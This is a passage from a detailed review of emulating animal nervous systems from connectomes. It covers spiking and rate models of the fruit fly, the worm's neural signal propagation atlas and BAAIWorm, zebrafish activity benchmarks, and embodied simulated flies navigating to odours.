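The model was right in 101 of 106 cases (95 per cent), though the paper reports only "greater than 90%". But a rule that always answered "no lift" would have been right in 92 cases (87 per cent). The model's predictions of lift are more informative. Ten of the 11 were correct, and the model found ten of the 14 types that produce lift. Excluding this test, the paper reports an accuracy of 84 per cent.

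The number 95 also appears in the paper as a measure of agreement between two versions of the model. When the team raised the weight per synapse by 30 per cent and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, the altered model agreed with the original on 95 per cent of the 164 predictions. The altered model scored 88 per cent against live flies.

These figures mostly count yes-or-no answers about two circuits, so they don't measure how much of a fly's brain or behaviour the model reproduces. Shiu and colleagues also warn that the model's absolute firing rates are probably wrong.

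The model's predictions depend much more on which connections excite and which inhibit than on the weight. Glutamate can do either in the fly, depending on the receptor, and about 24 per cent of FlyWire's neurons probably release it. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited feeding, and false positives in the light-activation test rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

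### What the modeller has to guess

Each simplification in the model fills a gap in the map.

| Missing from the map | What the 2024 model assumes |
|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | 0.275 mV everywhere, for excitation and inhibition alike |
| Electrical properties of each cell | Identical spiking neurons without shape |
| Gap junctions | None |
| Neuromodulation | None |
| Plasticity (synapses that change with experience) | Fixed weights, so no learning |
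| Ongoing activity | Silence until the modeller stimulates something |

Giving every synapse the same strength can greatly distort a model's response to smell. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the memory-storing Kenyon cells. When Minnick and colleagues ran the 2024 parameters unchanged on BANC, any odour activated 68 per cent, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. Most of it came from a loop between two groups of neurons in the antennal lobe, the fly's first relay for smell. The wrong sign on APL also affected this model, but silencing the labelled APL cell only lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to 61 per cent. Cutting the output of one class of excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe to 15 per cent of its original strength lowered the share to a median of about 7 per cent. They chose this correction because they already knew what the result should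 be, and nothing in the wiring diagram indicated that it was needed.

Neurons vary, as synapses do. Many neurons in the fly's early visual system never spike. CT1, one of the largest cells in the brain, spans a whole optic lobe, and its branches work almost independently. A model that treats CT1 as a single point with one voltage mixes signals that the fly keeps separate.

Gap junctions matter most in circuits that must act quickly. When something looms, a descending neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's take-off jump by exciting a motor neuron, and gap junctions couple the two cells. BANC has only 13 chemical synapses between them, eight on one side of the body and five on the other. By the arithmetic above, a spike through eight synapses raises the motor neuron's voltage by 0.35 mV, but the neuron needs 7 mV to fire, and in the simulation it stayed silent. Minnick and colleagues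 then added an artificial connection to represent the electrical one. The motor neuron began to respond when that connection was as strong as 104 synapses per side, and at 208 it fired once for every giant fibre spike.

Neuromodulation can change behaviour while the wiring stays the same. Hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and thirst on the water-sensing ones, so a fed fly and a starved one respond differently to the same drop of sugar water. The 2024 model doesn't include hunger or thirst. It also wrongly predicted that Usnea, a cell type flies need for feeding, had no role in the circuit. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, small proteins that act more slowly and more widely than ordinary transmitters. They disabled a neuropeptide-processing gene only in Usnea, and the flies fed as poorly as if Usnea had been silenced.

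Because the model assumes that neurons are silent at rest, inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. In live flies, a neuron called Phantom triggers feeding, although it is probably inhibitory. Its main target, Scapula, is probably inhibitory too, and connects to a neuron that drives MN9. If Scapula is normally active and suppresses feeding, Phantom would trigger feeding by inhibiting it. In the model, Scapula is never active, so Phantom can't trigger feeding this way.

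Adding random background activity is the obvious remedy for a silent model, but it causes other problems. DNa02, a descending neuron that turns a walking fly, shortens the strides of the legs on its own side. Driving it in the silent BANC model raised the activity of those legs' motor neurons. With a background input of 2 Hz to every neuron, driving it lowered their activity, as the fly's behaviour would suggest, but the effect fell just short of the threshold Minnick and colleagues had set in advance. The same background pushed MN9's response to sugar below the threshold set for that response. A real brain's ongoing activity has a structure that uniform noise lacks and that nobody can infer from a connectome.

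### Rates in place of spikes

A modeller can also leave out the spikes and track only how fast each neuron fires. In a typical rate model, the rate r_i follows

T dr_i/dt = −r_i + φ(Σ_j w_ij r_j + I_i)

where T is a time constant, I_i is input from outside the network, and φ turns the total input into a firing rate, with zero output below some threshold. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron gives an idea of what φ replaces. With the constants above, a steady input that would otherwise settle the voltage 14 mV above rest makes the neuron fire every 2.2 + 20 ln(14/7) ≈ 16 milliseconds, about 62 times a second. An input of 7 mV or less never makes it fire. The rate model keeps this curve, or a simpler one, and discards the timing of individual spikes.

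The influence score that the BANC team used is a rate model too, with φ removed and all the signs made positive.

Rate models suit neurons that signal with smoothly varying voltages. Their output also changes smoothly when a parameter changes, which makes them much easier to train. However, they lose any effect that depends on spikes arriving together. The choice between a rate model and a spiking model can determine the result. When Muñoz Arias ran leg circuits as a rate model, they produced a walking-like rhythm, but the same circuits built from spiking neurons almost never did.

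### Training the unknowns

A modeller can build a connectome-constrained network by searching for cell values that make the network perform its task, instead of giving every cell the same guessed values. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the circuits flies use to detect motion. The training was used to predict what individual neurons do, whereas other groups train networks to make a simulated body walk or fly.

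The team held the model's wiring fixed. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 repeating columns that correspond to the facets of the eye. Only some columns had been traced in detail, so the team combined partial reconstructions into one average pattern and repeated it across the eye. They took the synapse counts from that pattern, and used data on which transmitters and receptors each cell type produces to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits. The model neurons have voltages that vary smoothly, and they do not spike.

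The model had 734 numbers to train. Each cell type has its own time constant and resting voltage, and each pair of connected types has its own strength per synapse. Cells of the same type share these values, so a connection with ten synapses between two given types is always twice as strong as one with five. Without the connectome, the team would have had to estimate well over a million connection weights.

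Lappalainen and colleagues showed the model clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film, and trained it to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point of the image. A small additional network converted the neurons' activity into this estimate. Detecting motion requires comparing past and present, but the additional network received only the activity at the present instant, so the comparison had to happen among the model neurons. The training used no recordings of neural activity. The researchers repeated it 50 times, producing 50 models with different parameter values, and compared the models with measurements from 26 published studies.

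Some visual neurons respond to light getting brighter (ON) and others to light getting dimmer (OFF). Experiments had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the models, taken together, correctly predicted all 32. They also predicted that T4 and T5 cells are the fly's motion detectors, with T4 responding to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones. Individual details were sometimes wrong. For example, the simulated Tm4, an input cell to T5, responded to a flash of light with the opposite sign from the real cell.

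Training mattered more for some of these results than for others. Models with the full connectome but random values for the 734 parameters still predicted ON and OFF preferences well, so most of that success comes from the wiring and its signs. But they failed to predict the direction of motion. Models trained with only the connections between cell types, without the detailed wiring between cells, also predicted poorly, so motion detection needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

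These findings concern how well the trained model matches real neurons, not whether the fly's wiring helps a network learn. Dhiman (2026) tested the latter in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*. The connectome seemed to have a large early advantage over a random network that matched it only in overall counts, when both started from values already trained on the connectome. The advantage disappeared under stricter controls, with rewired networks that kept each neuron's number of connections, and Dhiman concluded that the weaker controls had produced it.

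### One connectome, many dynamics

The 50 trained models had the same wiring and the same task, but they did not all work the same way. They fell into three groups according to how they modelled T4c, a motion detector that responds to upward movement in real flies. T4c preferred upward movement in one group, downward movement in another, and had no preference in the third. The group that matched the fly did best on the task, with an average error of 5.297, but the group that had the direction backwards averaged 5.316, so a modeller without recordings from real flies would have had little reason to choose the correct group over the reversed one.

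In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem in general. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network, which stands for a real nervous system. Both networks have the same connectome, but the student starts with different cell and synapse properties. They found that a connectome is often not enough to determine the dynamics, even for networks that perform a specific task.

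The same connectome can produce different activity depending on the strength of its synapses. For example, two neurons might excite each other through ten synapses in each direction, in a rate model with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and both receive a brief input. If each synapse has a strength of 0.05, the total weight in each direction is 0.5, and the activity fades with a time constant of 20/(1 − 0.5) = 40 milliseconds. At a strength of 0.099, the time constant is 20/(1 − 0.99) = 2,000 milliseconds, or two seconds, which is long enough to serve as a short-term memory. At 0.11, the total weight exceeds 1 and the activity grows until something else stops it.

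Recording from one of the two neurons would show which case is real. Its rate of decay gives the missing strength, which then predicts the other neuron's activity. In their conference abstract, *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar likewise found that recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity in larger networks. They found that the number of neurons needed depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on the size of the network. If a thousand neurons rise and fall together, a few recordings may be enough. They applied the method to a movement circuit in the fly larva and to the adult's internal compass, and inferred the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance. Similarly, keeping only the motion-detection models in which T4c prefers upward movement also gives the correct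 ON and OFF preferences for two of its input cells, Mi4 and Mi9.

This is encouraging for modeling a brain from a map and a modest number of recordings. But the student in these studies obeys the same kind of equations as the teacher and lacks only the right parameter values. A real fly has gap junctions and neuromodulators that most models leave out, and recordings can't supply values for parameters a model doesn't have.

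Zanichelli and colleagues call for stimulating or silencing chosen cells as well as recording activity, because passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters. If the two neurons in the loop stay quiet during the recording, every strength from 0.05 to 0.11 fits the data perfectly.

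## What do the worm and the larval fish show about the limits of wiring?

No model of the worm has won acceptance as an emulation, although the worm's brain should be an easy case to emulate. It has 302 neurons, a laptop can simulate it, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Schons summarises the sceptics' complaint as "Still no convincing digital worm." The larval zebrafish, by contrast, has an unfinished connectome, but its brain is transparent, so researchers can record from most of its neurons at once.

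### What OpenWorm built

OpenWorm, an international open-science collaboration, began in 2011 and aimed to simulate the worm at every scale from ion channels to behaviour. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the goal as understanding how the animal's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The team designed the software in modules so that anyone could replace one part when better data arrived. The modules include c302, which builds the network of neurons, and Sibernetic, which simulates a soft body in fluid or gel. In *OpenWorm: overview and recent advances*, Sarma and colleagues (2018) hoped that biologists would use the platform routinely, for example to knock out any part of the simulated worm.

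The project produced a great deal of software and a simulated worm that crawls. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the worm's movement is basic, and it does not yet find food by smell, seek a preferred temperature or learn. Signals also run only from the neurons to the muscles, so the model does not run in a closed loop.

The modellers were short of data. The most direct way to measure a neuron's electrical properties is patch clamping, in which a researcher cuts through the worm's tough skin and attaches a fine glass electrode to one cell. Such recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they estimated the rest from related channels in other animals. Recording many neurons at once was also difficult, because the worm's body bends and squashes as it moves, and software loses track of which glowing dot in the recording is which neuron.

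### Activating neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues directly measured how neurons in the worm's head affect one another. They engineered worms so that light could activate any neuron and every neuron's nucleus glowed more brightly when calcium rose, a sign of activity. They used coloured labels to identify the cells. The team held each worm still, aimed a laser at a single neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and filmed the other neurons in the head. After 30 seconds they moved to another neuron, mostly in random order.

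Each session lasted up to 40 minutes, which allowed at most 80 stimulations, so the team combined results from 113 worms. The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of the possible pairs in the head. In each pair, one neuron was stimulated and the other observed.

Randi and colleagues called a pair functionally connected only if the second neuron's response stood out reliably from its fluctuations without stimulation. Of all the pairs, 1,310 (6 per cent) met this standard. They set the threshold for a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, so about 65 of the 1,310 could be false alarms. A separate test identified pairs in which the second neuron reliably did not respond. Many pairs passed neither test, so the true number of functional connections is probably higher.

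Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart, but a large fraction of directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

A fair comparison has to allow for indirect routes, because a signal from one neuron can reach another through several others. Randi and colleagues therefore ran a model of the whole network, with synapse counts from the connectome, signs inferred from gene expression, and standard assumptions about timing. They activated each model neuron in turn and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones, using the score

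R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the measured response of a pair, ŷ is the predicted response and ȳ is the average measured response. Perfect predictions score 1. Guessing the average for every pair scores 0. The connectome model scored below 0, even though the team had allowed it the best single factor for converting its voltages into brightness.

The same model does better by a looser standard, since pairs for which it predicted a large response tended to have larger measured responses. That trend was far too strong to be chance. Shiu and colleagues' fly model makes mostly yes-or-no predictions, and it might also do badly if someone could score the size of its responses pair by pair across the brain.

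### Signals that bypass the synapses

Randi and colleagues next let the strength and sign of every wired connection vary to fit the measurements, but allowed no new connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

The three-neuron circuit from the first section shows how this can happen. C has no synapses onto A, so the table's entry for C to A is 0. If C released a chemical that drifted to A and excited it, activating C would make A respond. Multiplying 0 by any strength gives 0, so fitting the strengths could not reproduce that response.

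Worm neurons do release such chemicals. They pack neuropeptides and some other transmitters into dense-core vesicles, small packets that can release their contents far from any synapse. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked UNC-31, a protein that helps with this release. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs were functionally connected in the mutants than in normal worms, and the connectome model matched the mutants better.

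The clearest example is the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. Activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, where the connectome model predicted none. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and depend on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four individual connectomes. In the mutants, the responses shrank or disappeared. All three types also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

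The team then found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in normal worms but reliably unconnected in the mutants. Signals passed within these pairs about as fast as within other connected pairs. Here neuropeptides seem to act like ordinary transmitters, although they are usually regarded as slow modulators.

Signalling outside synapses explains only part of the mismatch. The 53 pairs are 4 per cent of the functional connections, although the real share is probably larger because many pairs may communicate by both routes. The connectome model still fitted the mutants poorly. Some of the remaining error may come from wrong signs. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY through glutamate, but it excites AIY through a neuropeptide. The model's timing assumptions could also be wrong, as could the measurements. The engineered worms crawl at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres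 per second when free, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, and their signals may differ too.

Bad modelling is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, because two of the findings do not depend on the connectome model. Some pairs of neurons with direct synapses show no response, and the neuron RID strongly affects cells that it barely connects to.

Randi and colleagues also built a simulation from their measurements. For each connected pair they estimated a kernel, k, which converts the activity x of the first neuron into the response y of the second:

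y(t) = ∫ k(s) x(t − s) ds

The kernel describes how strongly the first neuron's activity s seconds ago affects the second neuron's activity now. It combines the effects of every route between the two cells, whether wired or chemical. Simulations with these kernels predicted which neurons' activity rises and falls together in undisturbed worms better than the connectome model did. But a kernel doesn't show which cells or chemicals carried the signal, only their total effect, so the simulation may fail if someone removes a neuron in the middle of a route.

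Biologists are now mapping these chemical routes too. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) charts which neurons could signal to which others through neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues count 461 known peptide-receptor pairings and report that no existing simulation of the worm accounts for neuropeptides. A matching peptide and receptor show only that two cells could communicate. Finding out whether they do requires stimulating one cell and watching the other, as Randi and colleagues point out in their 2022 preprint.

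Chemical signals can also determine whether a behaviour happens at all. A worm escaping a bad smell reverses and then turns. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* (2026) describes experiments at MIT in which worms without tyramine, a neuromodulator related to noradrenaline, got stuck in reverse or failed to make the planned turn.

### BAAIWorm

The most detailed working model of the worm is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. They reused OpenWorm's cell shapes, synapse models and three-dimensional body, and added the missing feedback from the environment to the neurons. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026), a review of models that combine a nervous system with a body, names it as one of the key works of recent years.

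The model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles, and the simulation of its movement through simplified water runs in real time. When the simulated worm senses a chemical gradient, it zigzags along the gradient as a real worm does.

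Much of the model is fitted. Zhao and colleagues checked five representative neurons against patch-clamp recordings and set the others' parameters according to functional group. An optimisation program then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The adjusted synapses did not have to strictly match each neuron's known transmitter.

BAAIWorm does not fully pass any of the four tests from the first section. It comes closest on behaviour, because its zigzag movement looks realistic. But zigzagging is only one behaviour, and Schons calls the repertoires of OpenWorm and BAAIWorm "limited and often inaccurate".

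The second test is whether a model can predict activity in fresh recordings. BAAIWorm's correlations between pairs of neurons differ from the recorded ones by a mean squared error of 0.076. This is equivalent to a root-mean-square error of 0.28, which is sizeable on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the model was optimised to reproduce the recorded activity, the error measures how well the fitting worked and is little evidence of how well the model predicts.

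Zhao and colleagues came closest to the third test, perturbing chosen cells, when they removed all the synapses, all the gap junctions or the neurons' branches from the model. This impaired its forward movement, but almost any model would fail after such drastic damage. A better test would be to activate the model's neurons one at a time and compare the responses with Randi and colleagues' atlas. The fourth test, a new situation, remains open for this model, which has only one behaviour.

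BAAIWorm also does not meet Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a "minimal brain emulation", because it contains only 45 per cent of the worm's neurons.

### The plan to perturb everything

In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed a much larger effort, in which they would systematically stimulate the worm's neurons until they knew how every neuron turns its inputs into an output, and then use that knowledge to simulate everything the worm does. Randi and colleagues' atlas resembles a first step, but they stimulated one neuron at a time, which cannot show how a neuron combines inputs. For example, a neuron might respond only when two others are active together.

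Testing combinations takes far longer. The worm's head has 188 neurons, which make 17,578 pairs and about 1.09 million groups of three. At one stimulation every 30 seconds, testing every pair once would take 146 hours, and testing every group of three once would take about 9,100 hours. Researchers would also need many repeats, because responses vary from trial to trial and from worm to worm. They could shorten the list by focusing on neurons that share a target.

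According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the proposal assumes thousands of hours of experiments, but by September 2025 its backers had not published specific numbers or a request for funding. No dedicated organisation had taken on the worm. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, argued in 2021 that the field needed something like an Allen Institute for worms, with all the necessary specialists in one place.

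Smaller groups have done parts of the work. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* names Randi and colleagues' dataset as the main one for checking the project's simulated neural activity. In December 2025, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* described a model of the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. The researchers stimulated the simulated neurons one by one and compared the results with the measured atlas, which is the kind of test BAAIWorm needs. Without stimulation, the network settled into a state that favoured forward movement.

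Other researchers record from freely moving worms. Atanas and colleagues imaged about 150 head neurons in roughly 60 worms, for about 1,000 minutes in total. Scientific American reported on similar work in 40 worms. It quoted Timothy Mosca, an outside neuroscientist, who was impressed but noted that the recordings show activity only in the neurons' nuclei, not in the connections between neurons.

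Researchers can also skip the wiring and train a neural network to forecast activity, as Simeon and colleagues did in 2024 with recordings from 284 worms. Their best models predicted about the next 20 seconds. Each doubling of the training data cut the error by a factor of 1.57, and the team estimated that forecasting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. That estimate is a rough guide at best, because it extends the trend to 30 times the available data.

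### Recording nearly a whole brain

The larval zebrafish has over 300 times as many neurons as the worm, but researchers can record a larger share of them. By 2013 one group had recorded about 80,000 neurons once per second, which is roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. The fish's head also has to stay fixed in a gel, although its tail can move. Wang and colleagues (2023) used newer sensors that respond directly to voltage to record between 25,000 and 33,000 neurons 200 times per second, but reported data from only one fish.

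The Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, or ZAPBench, tests how well models can forecast the neural activity in one such recording. Lueckmann and colleagues recorded over 70,000 neurons in a single fish for about two hours while it saw moving gratings, flashes and other patterns. Electrodes picked up signals from its motor nerves, so that when the fish tried to swim, the scene moved as it would in open water. Each model receives a stretch of past activity and predicts what comes next. Its score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual brightness. Models can train on most of the recording from eight visual tasks, but a ninth is kept for testing.

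Immer and colleagues (2025) entered a model that predicts the next frames of the three-dimensional video without first separating it into neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it outperformed models of individual neurons when both saw a short stretch of past activity, and did about as well when both saw a longer one. In the ninth task, it generalised better one second ahead than further ahead. Pre-training on two other fish did not help.

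Two hours at one reading per second gives only about 7,200 time points, which is very little data for learning how 70,000 neurons behave. The short-term scoring also has a weakness, because calcium signals fade slowly. Part of each second's brightness is left over from the second before, so a model can score fairly well by predicting that little will change.

ZAPBench resembles the second of the four tests, since it scores models on activity they haven't seen. But Immer and colleagues' model contains no neurons or synapses, so it would still be a simulation even if it scored very well, much like the language model trained on a diary. The benchmark will become more useful for emulation when the connectome of the same fish is finished. Researchers could then test whether the real wiring improves the forecasts more than a null network does.

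A smaller study suggests it might. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) reconstructed about 3,000 neurons in the part of the brainstem that holds the eyes steady. They built a simple rate model in which each connection's weight was its share of the receiving neuron's synapses, the same rule the BANC team later used for its influence score. The map came from one fish, but the model correctly predicted how strongly each population of neurons responds to eye position in 20 others. This circuit does one well-defined job, and biologists already knew a lot about it, including many of its transmitters.

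### A fish that holds its place in a stream

Larval zebrafish swim to keep up when the scene around them drifts, which stops a current from carrying them away. Liu and colleagues modelled this behaviour in simZFish, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025. The model has a seven-segment body in simulated water, with two cameras for eyes. The network between the eyes and the tail is based on earlier recordings of 3,070 neurons in 12 fish and the behaviour of 38 others, not on a connectome. Each unit in the network represents a population of similar neurons.

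Liu and colleagues compared the model's behaviour and activity with those of real fish, then put the same controller into a swimming robot. Both the simulated fish and the robot held their position in moving water using vision alone, so vision is sufficient for the task, though real fish may also use other senses. The results also show that a network far simpler than the fish's brain can produce a realistic behaviour, given a good body, realistic eyes and recordings of the right cells.

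The same result limits what anyone can conclude from a lifelike simulated animal. The simZFish network handles one reflex, so its success provides almost no evidence of how the rest of the fish's brain works.

### Missing data or an awkward animal?

Zanichelli and colleagues blame the slow progress of early worm emulation projects on missing data, since the projects had a wiring diagram but almost no recordings. If they are right, the failure to emulate the worm doesn't count heavily against emulating other animals, because modellers only recently obtained the data they needed. Randi and colleagues' kernels support this explanation, since a simulation built from measured responses did better than one built from anatomy.

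Another explanation is that the worm is unusually hard to model because most of its neurons seem not to spike. A spiking neuron doesn't fire when its input stays below a threshold, so small errors in a model may not spread. A neuron whose voltage varies smoothly can pass those errors on to the neurons it connects to. If this is the main obstacle, flies and fish should be easier to model per neuron.

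The fly's visual system counts against that explanation. Many of its neurons do not spike either, yet Lappalainen and colleagues' models predicted their ON and OFF preferences well. The circuit's regular layout helped, but smooth voltages alone do not prevent a model based on wiring from working.

The worm's small size may also make it hard to model from wiring alone. Neuropeptides spread by diffusion, which works best over short distances, and the whole animal is only a millimetre long. Randi and colleagues suggest that these signals may be slower and reach less far in larger brains. Neuropeptides would still matter there to some extent, because flies need one in the Usnea cells to feed normally. Worms also differ from one another. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so a model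 that takes its wiring from one worm and its recordings from another starts with errors.

Missing data is the better explanation, if "data" includes the chemical signals. More recordings would not have fixed a model that couldn't represent those signals, as the failed attempt to fit the wired connections showed. The zebrafish will provide a cleaner test because its neurons spike and researchers will soon have both a nearly complete recording and a finished connectome from the same animal. If models built from both still can't predict the effects of activating or silencing a group of cells, neither smooth voltages like the worm's nor a mismatch between animals will explain the failure.

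## What does the fly's wiring do in a simulated body without training?

Models of the worm and the larval fish depend heavily on recordings of neural activity, which are scarce for the adult fly. But the fly's map now runs from its sensory neurons to the motor neurons of its legs, so researchers can try the simpler approach of connecting the wiring to a simulated body without fitting anything. Two preprints from late 2026 report such experiments, one by Minnick and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the other by Muñoz Arias, who worked alone in Groningen and had an AI coding assistant write most of his code. The preprints agree on a good deal, but they give very different explanations for the most striking result, a simulated fly that finds its way to a smell.

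"Untrained" here means that nobody adjusted the network to make the body walk or navigate. Both studies use Shiu and colleagues' neuron equations, whose weight per synapse was originally tuned on feeding.

### A body that can already walk

Both studies use NeuroMechFly v2, a simulated female fly that Wang-Chen and colleagues at EPFL published in 2024. It runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates forces and collisions in steps of a tenth of a millisecond or less. The body has jointed legs with sticky feet, compound eyes, odour sensors on its head and contact sensors on its legs, but no detailed muscles. In their review, Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that body models often simplify muscles and sense organs, and that modellers often have to guess how strong each joint is because nobody has measured it.

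NeuroMechFly also comes with a walking controller. Each leg has an oscillator that moves it through a step, links between the oscillators keep the legs stepping in the right order, and two reflexes help when a leg stumbles or loses its footing. The controller can make the body walk across a floor without a connectome. When a connectome is said to drive NeuroMechFly, the controller may therefore be coordinating the six legs entirely on its own.

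### Fifteen known pathways

Minnick and colleagues first tested their network without a body. They built it from BANC, a wiring map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, using 172,433 model neurons. Of these, 6,404 have labels such as glia or trachea and should have been left out, but they have only 0.07 per cent of the output synapses and probably did little harm.

The team chose 15 pathways whose function biologists know from living flies. They set the criteria for success in advance, then stimulated the start of each pathway and measured the firing of its target. To pass, a pathway had to affect its target clearly, lose more than half of that effect in a rewired network, and match the living fly on a chosen measure. The rewired network gave the neurons random partners but kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections, and the sign and synapse count of each outgoing connection.

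| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Passed (7) | Sugar on the mouthparts drives feeding; bitter taste suppresses it; the looming detectors LPLC2 drive the giant fibre, alone and together with LC4; DNa02 and PFL3 steer; DNg12 drives the front legs, which groom |
| Passed in part (4) | Giant fibre to jump muscle (only with an added gap junction); DNa01 steering and DNp09 walking (only with background activity, and DNp09 with the wrong sign); MDN backward walking (the model cannot show direction) |
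| Failed (4) | Sugar on the legs; LC4 alone at the chosen rate; the visual neurons LC16 and LC10a |

Strong bitter input almost silenced the feeding motor neuron MN9, as it should. The team had predicted in writing that this test would fail, because the most direct route from the bitter neurons to MN9 is mostly excitatory.

Two of the seven passes, DNa02 and PFL3, are weaker than they look. Both passed because they raised activity in the leg motor neurons on the stimulated side. As the team report, this lengthens the steps on that side in NeuroMechFly and turns the simulated fly away from it, whereas DNa02 turns a real fly towards it.

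Steering with DNa01 worked better once the network was in the body and the smell neurons supplied some ongoing activity. The team switched off every steering rule they had written and stimulated one DNa01 neuron for two seconds. Stimulating the left neuron turned the fly 116 degrees to the left, and stimulating the right one turned it 150 degrees to the right. In rewired networks, the fly turned left whichever neuron they stimulated. This is some of the best evidence in the preprint that the wiring itself can steer.

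### The 2 per cent rule

Minnick and colleagues found that a pathway works in their model if it supplies about 2 per cent or more of its target's input synapses. The relay neurons that carry the signal from sugar on the mouthparts to MN9 supply 7.6 per cent of its input. The relays for sugar on the legs supply 0.02 per cent, and MN9 stays silent.

It is uncertain exactly how much of a target neuron's input a pathway must supply to make the target respond, because none of the natural pathways tested onto a single identified target supplied between 0.5 and 2.2 per cent. The required share also depends on the firing rate. LC4 supplies 2.2 per cent of the giant fibre's input, which is too little when LC4 fires at 40 Hz but enough at 80 Hz. The artificial connection that stood in for the gap junction had to reach 7.9 per cent before the jump motor neuron responded.

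A pathway probably works when it has enough synapses firing fast enough, which for neurons of this size comes to roughly 2 per cent of their input synapses. The two MN9 cells have 4,608 input synapses between them, so 2 per cent is about 46 per cell. That is close to the 51 synapses that can hold a model neuron at its threshold when they fire at 100 Hz. The team say that the boundary is specific to this model at its published weight, but they also offer it as a prediction that biologists can test in flies.

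### A fly that finds the odour

Minnick and colleagues then put the network in the body and released it in nine walled arenas containing 32 odour sources in total. They ran 20 simulated flies, each with different random input, and gave each fly 20 seconds per arena. The intact fly reached an average of 30.25 sources (95 per cent), and the rewired fly reached 5.80 (18 per cent). A fly without the mushroom body, the centre for learning about smells, reached 3.45. A random walk at the same speed reached 2.20.

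They also recorded the intact fly's leg commands and replayed them, regardless of sensory input, from a starting position rotated by 30 degrees. With the replayed commands, the fly reached only 2 per cent of the sources, compared with 94 per cent when it started from the same rotated position and could sense its surroundings. The preprint's abstract concludes that navigation needs both the measured wiring and sensory feedback.

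That conclusion depends on the interface. Every 50 milliseconds, a program converts the odour and any looming objects into firing in the sensory neurons, and lets the network run. It then uses the firing of each leg's motor neurons to set the length of that leg's steps. NeuroMechFly's own controller does the stepping. To steer towards an odour, the program shortens the steps on the side where the smell is stronger, multiplying them by

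1 − 0.8 |e| v

Here e measures the difference in odour between the left and right sides of the head. The program reads this difference directly from the arena, so it does not pass through the network. A difference of half a per cent brings |e| almost to 1. At that difference, the smell neurons on the two sides fire at 120.4 and 119.6 Hz, so the network receives very little information about where the smell comes from.

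The network supplies v, the valence, through 104 mushroom-body output neurons. Some of these neurons make real flies approach a smell, and others make them avoid it. To calculate v, the program subtracts the number of spikes in the avoidance neurons from the number in the approach neurons and divides by a fixed number. In the intact fly, v averages 1.41. With |e| near 1, the formula then gives a value below zero, which the program raises to its minimum of 0.3, and the fly turns sharply towards the smell. In the rewired fly, v is 0.11, so the formula gives 0.91 and the fly barely turns.

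### The loop without the rule

Muñoz Arias rebuilt this loop from the published description and changed its parts one at a time. In one set of runs he switched off the odour rule. In another he kept the rule but fixed v at 1 whatever the network did. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

| Network | Original result | Rebuild, rule on | Rebuild, rule on, v fixed at 1 | Rebuild, rule off |
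|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30.25 | 22.8 | 23.5 | 1.9 |
| Rewired | 5.80 | 6.2 | 22.9 | – |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 | 2.7 | 24.8 | – |
| Random walk, no network | 2.20 | 1.9 | – | – |

Without the hand-written rule, the intact fly navigated no better than a random walk, even though its network still produced the full valence. When the valence was held fixed, the rewired fly and the fly without a mushroom body navigated about as well as the intact one. Muñoz Arias concludes that the navigation came from the rule and that the wiring affected it only through one number.

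The intact fly in his rebuild reached 71 per cent of the sources, compared with 95 per cent in the original, so it missed the standard he had set in advance of coming within 15 percentage points. He also had to fill gaps in the description, including the layouts of the arenas. But these differences can't easily explain a fall from 22.8 sources to 1.9, because both figures come from the same rebuilt loop.

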